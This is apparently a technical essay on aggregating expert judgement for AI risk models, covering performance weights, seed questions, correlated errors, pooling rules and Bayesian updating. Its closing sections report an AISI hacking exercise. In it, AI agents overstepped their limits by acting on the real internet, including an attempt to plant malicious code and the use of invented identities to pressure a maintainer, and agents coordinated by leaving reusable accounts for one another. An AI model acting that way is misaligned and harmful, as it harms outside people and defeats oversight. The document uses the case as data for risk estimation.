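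Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question biases the test against accuracy-based weights. In their example, two experts give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts have equal weights and the panel's forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's. The first expert then gets four times the weight, and the panel gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head shifts the weight to the second expert instead, so the panel always gives the removed result less than a 50% chance.

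This bias is real, but the example is also evidence against the weights. A new toss would land heads half the time, so the unbalanced panel would give the actual result a geometric average probability of 0.47. That is much better than 0.32 but still worse than the 0.5 from equal weights.

Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions into one set for calculating the weights and another for testing them, instead of removing one question at a time. Colson and Cooke later applied Eggstaff's program to 33 newer studies, with panels of four to 21 experts and seven to 17 seed questions. They focused on splits that used 80% of the questions to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies, including the earlier 33.

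| Test | Studies | Performance weights did better in |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all divisions | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of questions set the weights | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, same method | 49 | 42 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the last three results, but the advantage is much smaller than it appeared in the original tests. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the weighted panel's score, calibration multiplied by information, was 3.36 times that of the equally weighted panel when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. On new questions, it was 1.44 times as high. In the larger collection, the ratio was 1.63, but it was only about 1.2 in studies where the best expert's own calibration score was below 0.5, so weighting adds little when a panel has no good expert.

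The whole gain from performance weighting comes from narrower ranges. On new questions, the performance-weighted panels in the 49 studies had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, because individual experts' scores often differ by factors of thousands. That is a fair argument, but multiplying the calibration and information scores makes sense only if doubling the information makes up for halving the calibration score. A regulator mainly concerned about rare, very large losses could reasonably prefer the wider, better calibrated ranges.

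The weights improved single best estimates less. The published error ratios imply that the equally weighted panel's median was typically about 13% further from the true value than the performance-weighted panel's.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts score better only through luck. For each of 49 studies, they created 1,000 panels of imaginary experts by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the real panel's members. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should be higher than 95% of the shuffled panels' scores in two or three studies. It was higher in 20, which shows that differences between experts are real and persist from question to question.

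They infer from this that equal weights can't be as good as performance weights. That goes too far, because even if experts reliably differ in accuracy, a handful of questions may measure the differences too poorly to set good weights. Their own example, a 2018 study of ice sheets, shows how unstable the weights can be. In that study, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. When the researchers set the weights using different sets of 13 of these questions, only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of it.

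The tests have two other limits. With ten seed questions, the 80% split leaves only two for checking calibration. Cooke, who created the model, also co-wrote the two most favourable reviews. The reviews' data are public, so independent statisticians could repeat the analysis with a measure that gives calibration more weight.

*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applies performance weights to panels of language models. The models answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, with a fifth of the questions in each subject used as seeds. The weights raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.0% for three similarly strong models, and from 83.8% to 87.8% for seven models of unequal strength. But the best of the seven scored 88.0% alone, so the weights mostly undid the harm of including weaker models.

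Zheng and Zhang scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, instead of using Cooke's calibration score. Colson and Cooke advise against adding up scores question by question, because an expert who always gives heads a 50% probability gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 100 heads or 50. That is true of a single expert, but weights depend on how experts compare, and a rival who had said 90% would score far better than the first expert if all 100 tosses came up heads.

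### Seed questions for AI risk

The classical model needs questions that resemble the nodes and have answers the analyst can get soon. AI risk offers at least three sources.

| Possible seed question | What a good answer requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What will the next AI system score on a hacking benchmark? | Knowledge of AI progress | Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together |
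| How many attacks will hospitals report next quarter? | Knowledge of how common the crime is | The count also depends on what hospitals choose to report |
| What did an unpublished trial or red-team exercise find? | Knowledge of how much AI helps with a task | Few exist, and developers may share only the results they like |

Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect, and Lorenz and Fritz used them in this way to test their simulated experts. The question has to state who runs the benchmark and how. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe complained that results have no standard reporting format, which makes scores from different organisations hard to compare.

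Incident counts are closer to the harm, but an expert can often forecast them well by repeating the previous quarter's figure. This requires no understanding of attackers and stops working when a new AI system changes their behaviour.

Seed questions based on unpublished evaluations are the best match for a step probability, especially if the evaluations measure how people perform a task with and without AI. For example, a modeller with early access to the results of the laboratory trial described earlier could have turned each measured task into a seed question.

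Different nodes also need different seed questions, because an expert who predicts hacking scores well should not gain extra influence over estimates of ransom payments. Ten seed questions for each of four groups of nodes would add 120 numbers to the 400 each expert supplied in the ransomware study.

Even well-matched seed questions may not identify the experts who are most accurate about rare harms. The tests of performance weights used some seed questions to predict performance on others from the same study, and the quantities that the studies set out to estimate rarely became known. An expert on today's criminals may do well on every available question but have no special insight into attacks that nobody has yet attempted.

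Accuracy is also harder to test when probabilities are small. Suppose an expert gives each event of a certain kind a 0.1% chance, when the true chance is 1%. The analyst would need about 300 such questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event occur. One occurrence would still be weak evidence of an error, since there would be a 26% chance of at least one if the expert were right. Ten questions that test 5% and 95% quantiles can't detect such an error.

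For Lorenz and Fritz, failing questions with known answers disqualifies an estimator, but passing them does not prove that the estimator's other estimates are right. This is a sensible way to use such seed questions with human experts too. The modeller could exclude people with very poor scores, weight the rest equally, and report how the result would change under the classical model.

### When one surprise affects every seed question

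The calibration formula assumes that the true values fall into the expert's intervals independently of one another. Benchmark scores are unlikely to be independent in this way, because if AI improves faster than experts expected, most scores will land near the top of the experts' ranges or above them.

In the extreme case, ten seed questions always move together, so all ten true values land in the same interval. Even if that is one of the two middle intervals, T is 16 and the calibration score is 0.001, so a perfectly calibrated expert could never score higher. But someone who always predicts rapid progress might look well calibrated and receive most of the weight after being right about a single fact.

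Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, studied less extreme cases. In his simulations, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. He also examined three social science studies, on subjects such as political violence and oil markets, whose seed questions often concerned the same quantity in several regions or periods. He estimated that each study's 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones would.

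A simple correction replaces N in the formula for T with the effective number of questions. If the effective number for the ten seed questions in the earlier example is only six, the poorly calibrated expert's score rises from 0.002 to 0.03, and her colleague's from 0.83 to 0.91. The colleague's score is then about 30 times hers, down from 460 times. When Calleo applied plausible corrections to 45 published studies, more than 5% of the weight moved between experts in 29% to 44% of the studies.

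Correcting for dependence requires estimating it, and Calleo found that conclusions about individual experts change with how the analyst models it. It is safer to choose seed questions whose answers have different causes, such as one benchmark score, one count of attacks and one trial result, than to ask about ten benchmarks and correct the scores afterwards.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

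Experts' errors can also be correlated, because experts read the same threat reports, start from the same baseline figures and may misread a question in the same way. Averaging their estimates reduces the errors that differ between experts but not the errors they share.

Suppose the errors of n experts all have the same variance and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then the variance for a single expert multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent experts, it would be the single expert's variance divided by m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

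m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent experts. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so no panel with a correlation of 0.5 can be equivalent to more than two independent experts. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler derived such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

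| Experts | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 43 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Recruiting different kinds of experts therefore helps more than recruiting many of the same kind. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.6 within a field and 0.2 between fields. Nine experts from one field are then equivalent to 1.6 independent experts, while three experts from three different fields are equivalent to 2.1. Nine experts, three from each field, are equivalent to 2.6. Touzet and colleagues recommend diverse panels to average out individual biases, and this calculation shows why the experts have to differ in what they know and read, not only in their job titles.

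The spread of the experts' answers doesn't reveal errors they share. Suppose each of nine experts is typically off by 10 percentage points and the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.5. Their answers will typically differ from the panel's average by about 7 points. A modeller who assumes independence divides 7 by the square root of nine and concludes that the average is typically off by about 2.4 points. Its typical error is actually about 7.5 points, roughly three times as large.

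Nobody can measure r for the nine experts in the ransomware study, because calculating the correlation between their errors requires the true values, which are unknown. Wilson examined dependence in older studies that used the classical model and, according to Cooke and colleagues, found that very few experts had large error correlations between questions. This suggests that few experts err in the same direction on every question, but a panel could still share an error on one important node.

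With seed questions, the modeller can estimate the effective number of experts directly. If individual experts are typically off by 10 points and the panel's average is off by 7, the panel is equivalent to (10/7)² ≈ 2 independent experts. This requires all the seed questions to be on a comparable scale, and with only ten of them the estimate will be rough.

### Weights that take correlation into account

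The classical model scores each expert separately, so two good experts with the same information each receive a high weight. Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) gives weights that depend on the correlations too. For two unbiased experts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and follow bell curves, the first expert's weight is:

w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

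The second expert gets the remaining weight, 1 − w₁. Suppose the first expert is typically off by 5 points and the second by 10, and that the first puts a step's probability at 20% and the second at 32%.

| Correlation | First expert's weight | Second expert's weight | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 20.0% |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 16.0% |

With a correlation of 0.8, the combined estimate is lower than either expert's. Whatever misleads both experts affects the less accurate one more, so her higher answer suggests that both estimates are too high. The formula therefore subtracts part of the difference between them from the more accurate expert's estimate. The logic is correct, but few hospital managers would accept the result, and it depends heavily on a correlation that the modeller hardly knows. For nine experts, the modeller would have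 to estimate nine variances and 36 correlations. Ten seed questions provide only 90 errors for this, so equal weights may well do better in practice.

Discussion complicates this further because it can make each expert more accurate while making their errors more alike. Suppose nine experts are typically off by 10 points before a discussion, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. After the discussion, they are typically off by 8 points, but the correlation is 0.6. The typical error of their average rises slightly, from 6.1 to 6.4 points, even though each expert has improved. This could help explain why the groups in the reef study improved less than their members did.

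Discussion can still help by catching misread questions and other large mistakes. But the modeller should keep the private first-round answers and, wherever true values become known, compare their average with the average after discussion. If experts talked in two separate groups, as in the malware pilot, she should also treat answers from the same group as more correlated than answers from different groups. Shared errors are an even clearer problem when simulated profiles all run on one language model.

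### Moving a pooled estimate away from 50%

A plain average can be too cautious when experts have different evidence. Suppose three people start by giving an event a 50% chance. Each then sees a separate piece of evidence and raises her estimate to 70%, so their average is 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the pieces are independent given whether the event happens, someone who had seen all three would put the odds at 2.33³ = 12.7, a probability of 93%. If all three people saw the same evidence, 70% is correct.

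Moving a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1 for this reason is known as extremising. A common formula raises the pooled odds to a power:

new odds = (pooled odds)^a

In the example, *a* should be 3 if the experts' evidence is completely separate and 1 if it is the same. An analyst can estimate *a* from many past forecasts by similar panels. AI risk panels rarely have such a record, and their members usually share much of their evidence.

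The formula also assumes that everyone started from 50%. Suppose three experts start from a 20% chance that criminals will shut down ten hospitals next year, and each has separate evidence that raises her estimate to 30%. Multiplying the odds as before gives a combined probability of 56%. Extremising their 30% average with a = 2 gives 16%, which is below the 20% they started from, even though all three had evidence for a higher figure. In a model with a baseline, an adjustment for separate evidence should move the estimate away from the baseline rather than from 50%.

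Partition dependence is a different reason to move answers away from the middle. Correcting for it requires measuring the bias, and the correction does not depend on how many experts agree.

Extremising step probabilities usually has no justification. With complete information, the probability of a single event would be close to 0 or 1, so more evidence tends to move it towards one end. But a step probability is a success rate over many attempts, and a true rate of 20% stays at 20% however much the experts learn. Extremising the hospital model's three probabilities with a = 2 would change them from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.31 and 0.06. Expected harm would fall from $6 million a year to $1.4 million, with no new evidence about hospitals or attackers.

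## Combining experts before or after running the model

After choosing the experts' weights, a modeller must decide when to apply them. She can average the experts' answers at each node and run the model once, or run the model with each expert's answers and average the results. The choice can change the total a great deal because the model multiplies its inputs.

Suppose two equally weighted experts estimate the three steps of the hospital model. One gives 0.8 for every step and the other gives 0.2.

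averaging each step, then multiplying: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

multiplying for each expert, then averaging: (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2 = (51.2% + 0.8%)/2 = 26%

Averaging first puts expected harm at about $19 million a year, and averaging last puts it at $39 million.

Averaging first can also give the higher figure. Suppose an attack has only two steps. One expert gives attackers a 0.8 chance of entering the network and a 0.2 chance of then reaching the server. Her colleague gives 0.2 and 0.8. Both conclude that 16% of attempts succeed, but averaging each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

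### Covariance between an expert's answers

The gap between the two orders comes from the covariance between the experts' answers. For two steps:

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is positive if experts who give high answers for one step also give high answers for the other. Suppose one expert answers 0.8 for both steps and another answers 0.2 for both. Each differs from the average of 0.5 by 0.3, in the same direction on both steps, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and the average product is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. If one expert answers 0.8 and then 0.2, and the other answers 0.2 and then 0.8, the covariance is −0.09 and the average product is 0.16. When experts nearly agree, it hardly matters whether their answers are combined before or after running the model. If their answers for two steps typically differ from the average by 0.03, the covariance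 can't exceed 0.0009.

The better order depends on why the experts disagree. If one of them is right about all three steps and the modeller doesn't know which, 26% is correct. If instead the true probability is 0.5 at every step, and one expert habitually answers too high while the other answers too low, their errors cancel out in the averages. In that case 12.5% is correct, and running the model for each expert doubles the estimate. Seed questions can help the modeller tell these cases apart, because an expert who habitually answers too high should also do so on unrelated questions. Written reasons can help too, because experts who really disagree about AI should give arguments about AI.

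### Drawing every factor from one expert

Murray and colleagues keep each expert's answers together. For each run of the model, they pick one expert at random, with equal probability, and draw a value for every factor from the distributions they fitted to that expert's answers. After many runs, the results form a mixture of the experts' separate distributions for total risk.

If each factor were drawn from a randomly chosen expert, instead of one expert supplying every factor in a run, the average result would be the same as when the modeller averages the experts' answers first. Suppose two experts give probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at each of three steps. Only a quarter of the runs would use one person's answers throughout, and the average would fall from 26% to 12.5%. With nine experts and ten factors, the chance that all ten values come from the same person is about 1 in 387 million.

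Nearly every run would then simulate a scenario that no expert had in mind. One expert may expect AI to attract thousands of clumsy newcomers who mostly fail, while another expects a few skilled groups who mostly succeed. Mixing their answers can produce a scenario with thousands of attackers who mostly succeed.

Sampling by expert captures the covariance between experts, but not the links between one expert's uncertainties at different steps. The cyber models have no copula or common parent to represent those links, so even draws from a single expert can combine a useful AI system at one step with a useless one at the next.

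Murray and colleagues also tested which factors the uncertainty comes from. For each of their nine models, they measured how much the distribution of total risk changes when one of the four main factors (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage) is known. No single factor explained the uncertainty, and they conclude that all four contribute similarly. This conclusion needs some caution. Sampling by expert links the factors, so they can look equally important partly because the same people estimated them. In the example with 0.8 against 0.2, learning the value of any one step reveals which expert it came from, and therefore the total, so each step seems to account for all the uncertainty.

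A separate calculation in the same study divides the increase in risk among the factors. It averages each factor first and then multiplies the averages, which leaves out the covariance between factors. Suppose both experts give a baseline of 0.2 for each of three steps, and with AI one raises all three to 0.8 while the other changes nothing. The averages rise from 0.2 to 0.5, which implies that success becomes 15.6 times as likely. Running the model for each expert and then averaging the results gives a rise from 0.8% to 26%, or 32.5 times. The calculation can show which factor's average rose most, but its shares need not add up to the increase in the simulated total.

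### Arithmetic and geometric averages

In a simple chain, taking the geometric mean of the experts' answers gives the same result before or after running the model, because the geometric mean of several products equals the product of the geometric means. For two experts, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their answers, so 0.8 and 0.2 give √0.16 = 0.4. The chain's result is 6.4% either way.

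Combining experts before and after running the model no longer gives the same result when the model contains an OR gate. Suppose either of two routes is enough to enter a network. An expert who gives each route an 80% chance of success puts entry at 96%, and one who gives each route 20% puts it at 36%. The geometric mean of these results is 59%. Pooling the experts' estimates for each route first gives 40% per route, and the gate then returns 64%.

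Geometric means of probabilities also don't generally add up to 1. If two experts give success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their failure probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, so both pooled probabilities are 0.4 and the total is only 0.8. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead solves this. The odds of success are 4 and 0.25, their geometric mean is 1, and the pooled probability is 0.5. But then it matters again whether the experts are combined before or after running the model, even in a chain. The rules compare as follows for three steps, each with estimates of 0.8 and 0.2.

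| Pooling rule | Pool each step, then multiply | Multiply for each expert, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.5% | 26% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 12.5% | 8.4% |

Geometric pooling also gives great influence to anyone who answers close to zero. If eight experts say 50% and the ninth says 1 in 10,000, the geometric mean of their probabilities is 19%. If the ninth says 1 in a million, the geometric mean is 12%. The arithmetic mean is 44% in both cases. An answer of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts say.

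### Which pools keep a network's structure

A Bayesian network saves work by assuming that many of its nodes are independent of one another, at least when their parents are known. Even if every expert accepts those assumptions, the combined distribution may violate them. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, examine this problem for the two most common pooling methods. A linear pool takes the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities for each complete combination of outcomes. A logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean and rescales the results to add up to 1.

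The linear pool, which averages the experts' probabilities, can make two events dependent even when every expert considers them independent. In Pennock and Wellman's example, one expert gives the two events probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the other gives 0.8 and 0.6. The probability that both happen is 0.25 for the first expert and 0.48 for the second, which average to 0.365. If the events were independent in the pool, it would be 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.3575.

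This is the same covariance as before, and it makes sense because if the first event happens, the expert who gave it 0.8 looks more likely to be right, which raises the probability of the second event. If one expert gives 0.8 and the other 0.2 at each of three steps, the pooled probability of the second step rises from 50% to 68% once the first has succeeded. The experts' disagreement acts like a hidden common cause, as attackers' skill did earlier. A modeller who wants to represent uncertainty about which expert is right should accept this dependence.

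The logarithmic pool keeps two events independent if all the experts consider them so, and it keeps a structure in which one parent influences two children. It generally fails to keep two parents independent when they share a child. Suppose two experts agree that half of attackers have strong AI help, that half of servers are unwatched, and that the two are independent. They also agree that attackers encrypt the files with probability 0.5 in three of the four combinations. For strong AI help and an unwatched server, one expert says 0.9 and the other 0.1. The logarithmic pool gives less weight to this combination because the experts disagree about it. It puts the share of attackers with strong help at 44% overall, although both experts said 50%, and at 37.5% where the server is unwatched, so the two are no longer independent.

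Pennock and Wellman prove that the logarithmic pool keeps every independence that the experts share in a Markov network. This kind of network has lines instead of arrows, and each node is independent of all the others once its direct neighbours are known. A modeller can convert a Bayesian network into a Markov network by joining any parents that share a child and removing the arrowheads. Converting back to a Bayesian network may require many extra connections, so the combined network can need far larger tables than the experts filled in.

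Pennock and Wellman show that no combination rule meeting three modest conditions always preserves the independence of events that every expert considers independent. The rule must return the experts' distribution when they all agree, must not simply copy one expert, and must make the relative probability of two outcomes depend only on what the experts say about those two. Their work builds on a stricter result by Christian Genest and Carl Wagner, who considered all possible independencies, including ones that no network would show.

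If the modeller pools each conditional probability table separately, the result can depend on which way she draws the arrows. In another of Pennock and Wellman's examples, two experts estimate two linked events, and the modeller averages their tables. With the arrow from the first event to the second, the second has a pooled probability of 52.5%. If the modeller reverses the arrow and recalculates each expert's tables from the same beliefs, it is 63%. Pennock and Wellman use earlier proofs by Norman Dalkey and by Genest to show that no reasonable rule for pooling the tables separately makes the result depend only on what the experts believe and not on how the modeller draws the network. A risk modeller who has good causal reasons for the direction of her arrows can still average table by table, but she loses the covariance.

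With the linear pool, she can keep each expert's network separate, calculate the quantity she wants from each one, and average the answers, without building a combined network.

### Mean, median or geometric mean of the final risk

Running the model produces many values for the final risk, and the modeller usually has to report one. Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a competition run by the grant-maker Future Fund, shows how much the choice can matter. It estimates the chance that an AI system beyond human control causes a catastrophe. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, asking about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's model, and simulated 5,000 forecasts. Each forecast took its answer for every step from a randomly chosen respondent.

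The geometric mean of the odds was 1.6%, the plain average was about 9.6%, and just over half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%. A calculation that ignored the spread in the answers had given 18.7%. The results are skewed because one very low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can offset it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged.

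Critics objected that someone who is pessimistic about one step tends to be pessimistic about others, so mixing people's answers creates too many low forecasts. Bates had warned that the method is sensitive to such correlations, but he had found few strong ones. In response to the objection, he also multiplied each respondent's own answers together.

| How Bates combined the answers | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
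|---|---|---|
| Mixed between respondents | about 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Kept together for each respondent | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Missing answers explain some of the difference, but mixing apparently cut the average risk by almost half. The effects of modest correlations can add up over six steps.

Even with each person's answers kept together, the plain average is more than seven times the geometric mean. The modeller needs the plain average to calculate expected harm. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 50%. The plain average is 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3%. In 1,000 such cases, about 250 would end in catastrophe, but a modeller who used the geometric mean would expect only about 30.

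The median is the right figure for a statement such as "the risk is more likely than not below 3%". Some forecasters prefer pooled odds when combining people's overall judgements of one event, since a plain average barely distinguishes 99% from 99.99%. Bates leans towards pooled odds but thinks any single figure matters less than the whole distribution, because it makes sense to investigate whether the risk is very low or very high before spending heavily on it. That is good advice, but it doesn't make 1.6% the right probability to use for a bet.

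Human experts' results in the ransomware study were also heavily skewed. Murray and colleagues found that the mean total risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values. If the distribution is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the mean is at least 2.5 times the median. Anyone reporting only one of these figures should state which it is.

### Choosing an order

When every expert has answered every question, the modeller should run the model separately for each expert and take the weighted average of the results. Each expert needs a single weight for the whole model, because weights that vary from node to node would break up that expert's set of answers. She should also publish each expert's result, since a hospital manager who sees only an average of 26% can't tell that the results ranged from 0.8% to 51.2%. If she has good evidence that the experts' errors cancel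 out, she can instead average their answers at each step before running the model, and report the results of both methods.

With separate panels, no expert answers every question, so the modeller has to combine the experts within each panel before multiplying across panels. If a panel covers several nodes, she can still draw one member at a time and keep that person's answers together. Multiplying across panels assumes that the panels' errors are unrelated. She can test how much this assumption matters by pairing one panel's high answers with the other's high answers, and then with its low ones. If each panel has two members, who answer 80% and 20%, the combined probability is 34% with the first pairing and 16% with the second, compared with 25% if the errors are unrelated. When the range is that wide, the panels should discuss what could make them both wrong in the same direction.

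If experts disagree about the structure of the model, their nodes may not correspond, in which case averaging them makes no sense. The modeller should instead calculate the final result under each structure and average those results, weighted by how likely she thinks each structure is. Suppose one expert accepts the hospital model's three steps, with a 4% chance of success per attempt. Another thinks attackers can also get the files through a company that stores them for the hospital, and gives this route an independent 6% chance of success. The second structure gives 1 − 0.96 × 0.94 = 9.8%. With equal weights, the average is 6.9% and expected harm is $10.3 million a year, compared with $6 million under the first structure and $14.6 million under the second.

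Bates used only one structure, in which catastrophe requires every step to go wrong. Sampling more answers to the same six questions could not have shown how a different structure would change the result. Critics pointed out that a model with several routes to disaster could give a much higher figure, and Bates agreed that the chance of AI causing some kind of disaster was well above 1.6%.

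## Updating the estimates with few incidents and test results

A panel's estimates reflect what the experts knew when they answered, so the modeller may need to revise them as incidents and test results arrive. Touzet and colleagues recommend updating AI risk models repeatedly, and Jackson and colleagues count the ability to incorporate such evidence among the main advantages of Bayesian networks. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty lies in judging how much each observation should change the model.

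### Adding observations to a prior

Suppose an expert's prior for a probability is Beta(α, β), and the event then happens in s of n new cases. The posterior is:

Beta(α + s, β + n − s)

The two numbers α and β therefore act like successes and failures that the expert has already seen. The distribution fitted earlier to the encryption step, Beta(4, 13), has a mean of 0.235 and counts as much as 17 observed cases. If hospitals then record ten attackers on their servers, six of whom encrypt the files, the posterior is Beta(10, 17), with a mean of 0.37. If the expert had given the same mean with ten times the confidence, Beta(40, 130), the same data would raise the mean only to 0.26.

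Modellers often use a Gamma distribution, which has no upper limit, for a yearly rate. Gamma(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/*b* and counts as much as having observed *a* events in *b* years. If events are independent and the rate is constant, the distribution becomes Gamma(*a* + *k*, *b* + *t*) after *k* events in *t* more years.

Suppose two experts both expect criminals to shut down ten hospitals simultaneously about once a decade, a rate of 0.1 a year. One is unsure of this estimate, while the other is confident in it.

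| | Loose: Gamma(0.5, 5) | Firm: Gamma(5, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rate before the data | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 90% range before the data | 0.0004 to 0.38 | 0.04 to 0.18 |
| Mean after ten years without an event | 0.033 | 0.083 |
| Mean after ten years with three events | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The experts began with the same best guess, but after ten years without an incident their estimates differ by a factor of 2.5. Their stated uncertainty matters as much as their best guesses, and overconfident experts will update too slowly on new data.

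The modeller should also count only the years in which AI systems could have helped with such an attack. If they could have helped only in the last two of the ten years, the modeller should enter t = 2 for the AI-assisted rate. The means then fall only to 0.071 and 0.096.

### Records without a failure

When a record contains no failures, the updated estimate depends heavily on the prior for failure rates near zero, which experts rarely specify. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, uses only what the expert stated and fills in the rest of the prior with the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with it.

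Suppose an expert is 90% confident that an AI agent managing a hospital's backups causes a serious failure in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks, and says nothing more. In the worst case, all of that 90% is at exactly 1 in 1,000, and the other 10% is at whichever failure probability raises the estimate most after updating on the agent's record. After 100 tasks without a failure, that failure probability is about 1.1%. A much higher one would probably have caused a failure already, and a lower one would raise the estimate less.

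An agent with a failure probability of 0.1% has a 90.5% chance of a clean record over 100 tasks, and one with 1.13% has a 32.2% chance. The expected failure probability is then:

(0.9 × 0.905 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 0.322 × 1.13%) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.322) = 0.14%

The table compares this with an ordinary prior, Beta(1, 2301), that also puts 90% of its probability below 1 in 1,000.

| Tasks without a failure | Conservative estimate | Ordinary estimate |
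|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 0.043% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 0.042% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.030% |
| 10,000 | 0.10% | 0.008% |

The conservative estimate never falls below 0.1%, because nothing the expert said rules out a failure probability of exactly 1 in 1,000. To get a lower figure, the modeller has to ask her another question, such as how confident she is that the probability is below 1 in 100,000. The ordinary estimate keeps falling, but much of the reduction comes from a curve that the modeller chose.

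### Ten test runs out of 122

It is hard to decide how much a test result should change a risk estimate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed an example in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise that tested seven AI models on simulated networks. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet against people and organisations outside the exercise. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

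Suppose a modeller needs the probability that an AI agent takes such an action during a long task, and her experts' prior is Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 2%. Adding 10 events in 122 runs gives Beta(11, 161), and the mean rises to 6.4%. If she instead counts each run as a tenth of a real observation, she adds 1 event and 11.2 runs without one, which gives Beta(2, 60.2) and a mean of 3.2%.

Neither figure is a rate for AI systems in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI acknowledges that its choices partly enabled the behaviour and that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

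The total also hides large differences between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs involved its Claude Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Mean after updating Beta(1, 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2.4% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 1.1% |
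| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 6.4% |

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. By the formula given earlier for correlated experts, 122 runs with a correlation of 0.07 provide about as much information as 13 independent runs. A correlation that small could by itself justify counting each run as a tenth of a run, before any allowance for the unusual test conditions.

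A rate also depends on where the count starts. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, by Kumari, reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models did so in 0% to 13%. These figures are conditional on everything that had happened up to that point, so a modeller could use them for a late step in a chain, but not in place of the rate of nine in 43 runs.

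### Discounting evidence and borrowing it

Counting a run as a tenth of an observation is an example of a power prior. The modeller raises the likelihood of the less relevant data to a power w between 0 and 1, and uses the result as the prior for data that fit the question better. For a Beta prior, this gives:

Beta(α + w × s, β + w × (n − s))

The AISI runs raise the 2% estimate to 5.4% with w = 0.5, but only to 2.1% with w = 0.01. Nobody can calculate the right weight from the runs, so experts should choose it after reading how the test worked but before seeing the result. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the result can find a reason to choose a smaller weight.

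Discounting weakens evidence but does not correct a bias in it. If AISI had recorded 1,000 events in 12,200 runs, a weight of 0.1 would still bring the estimate to 8.0%, close to the raw share. A modeller who thinks open internet access and missing filters raised the rate has to represent those conditions explicitly, for example as parents of the node.

There are also reasons not to discount the runs almost entirely. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation, but this may not mean that it would leave real people alone. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that it frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating unwanted behaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model reasons that the test is a simulation.

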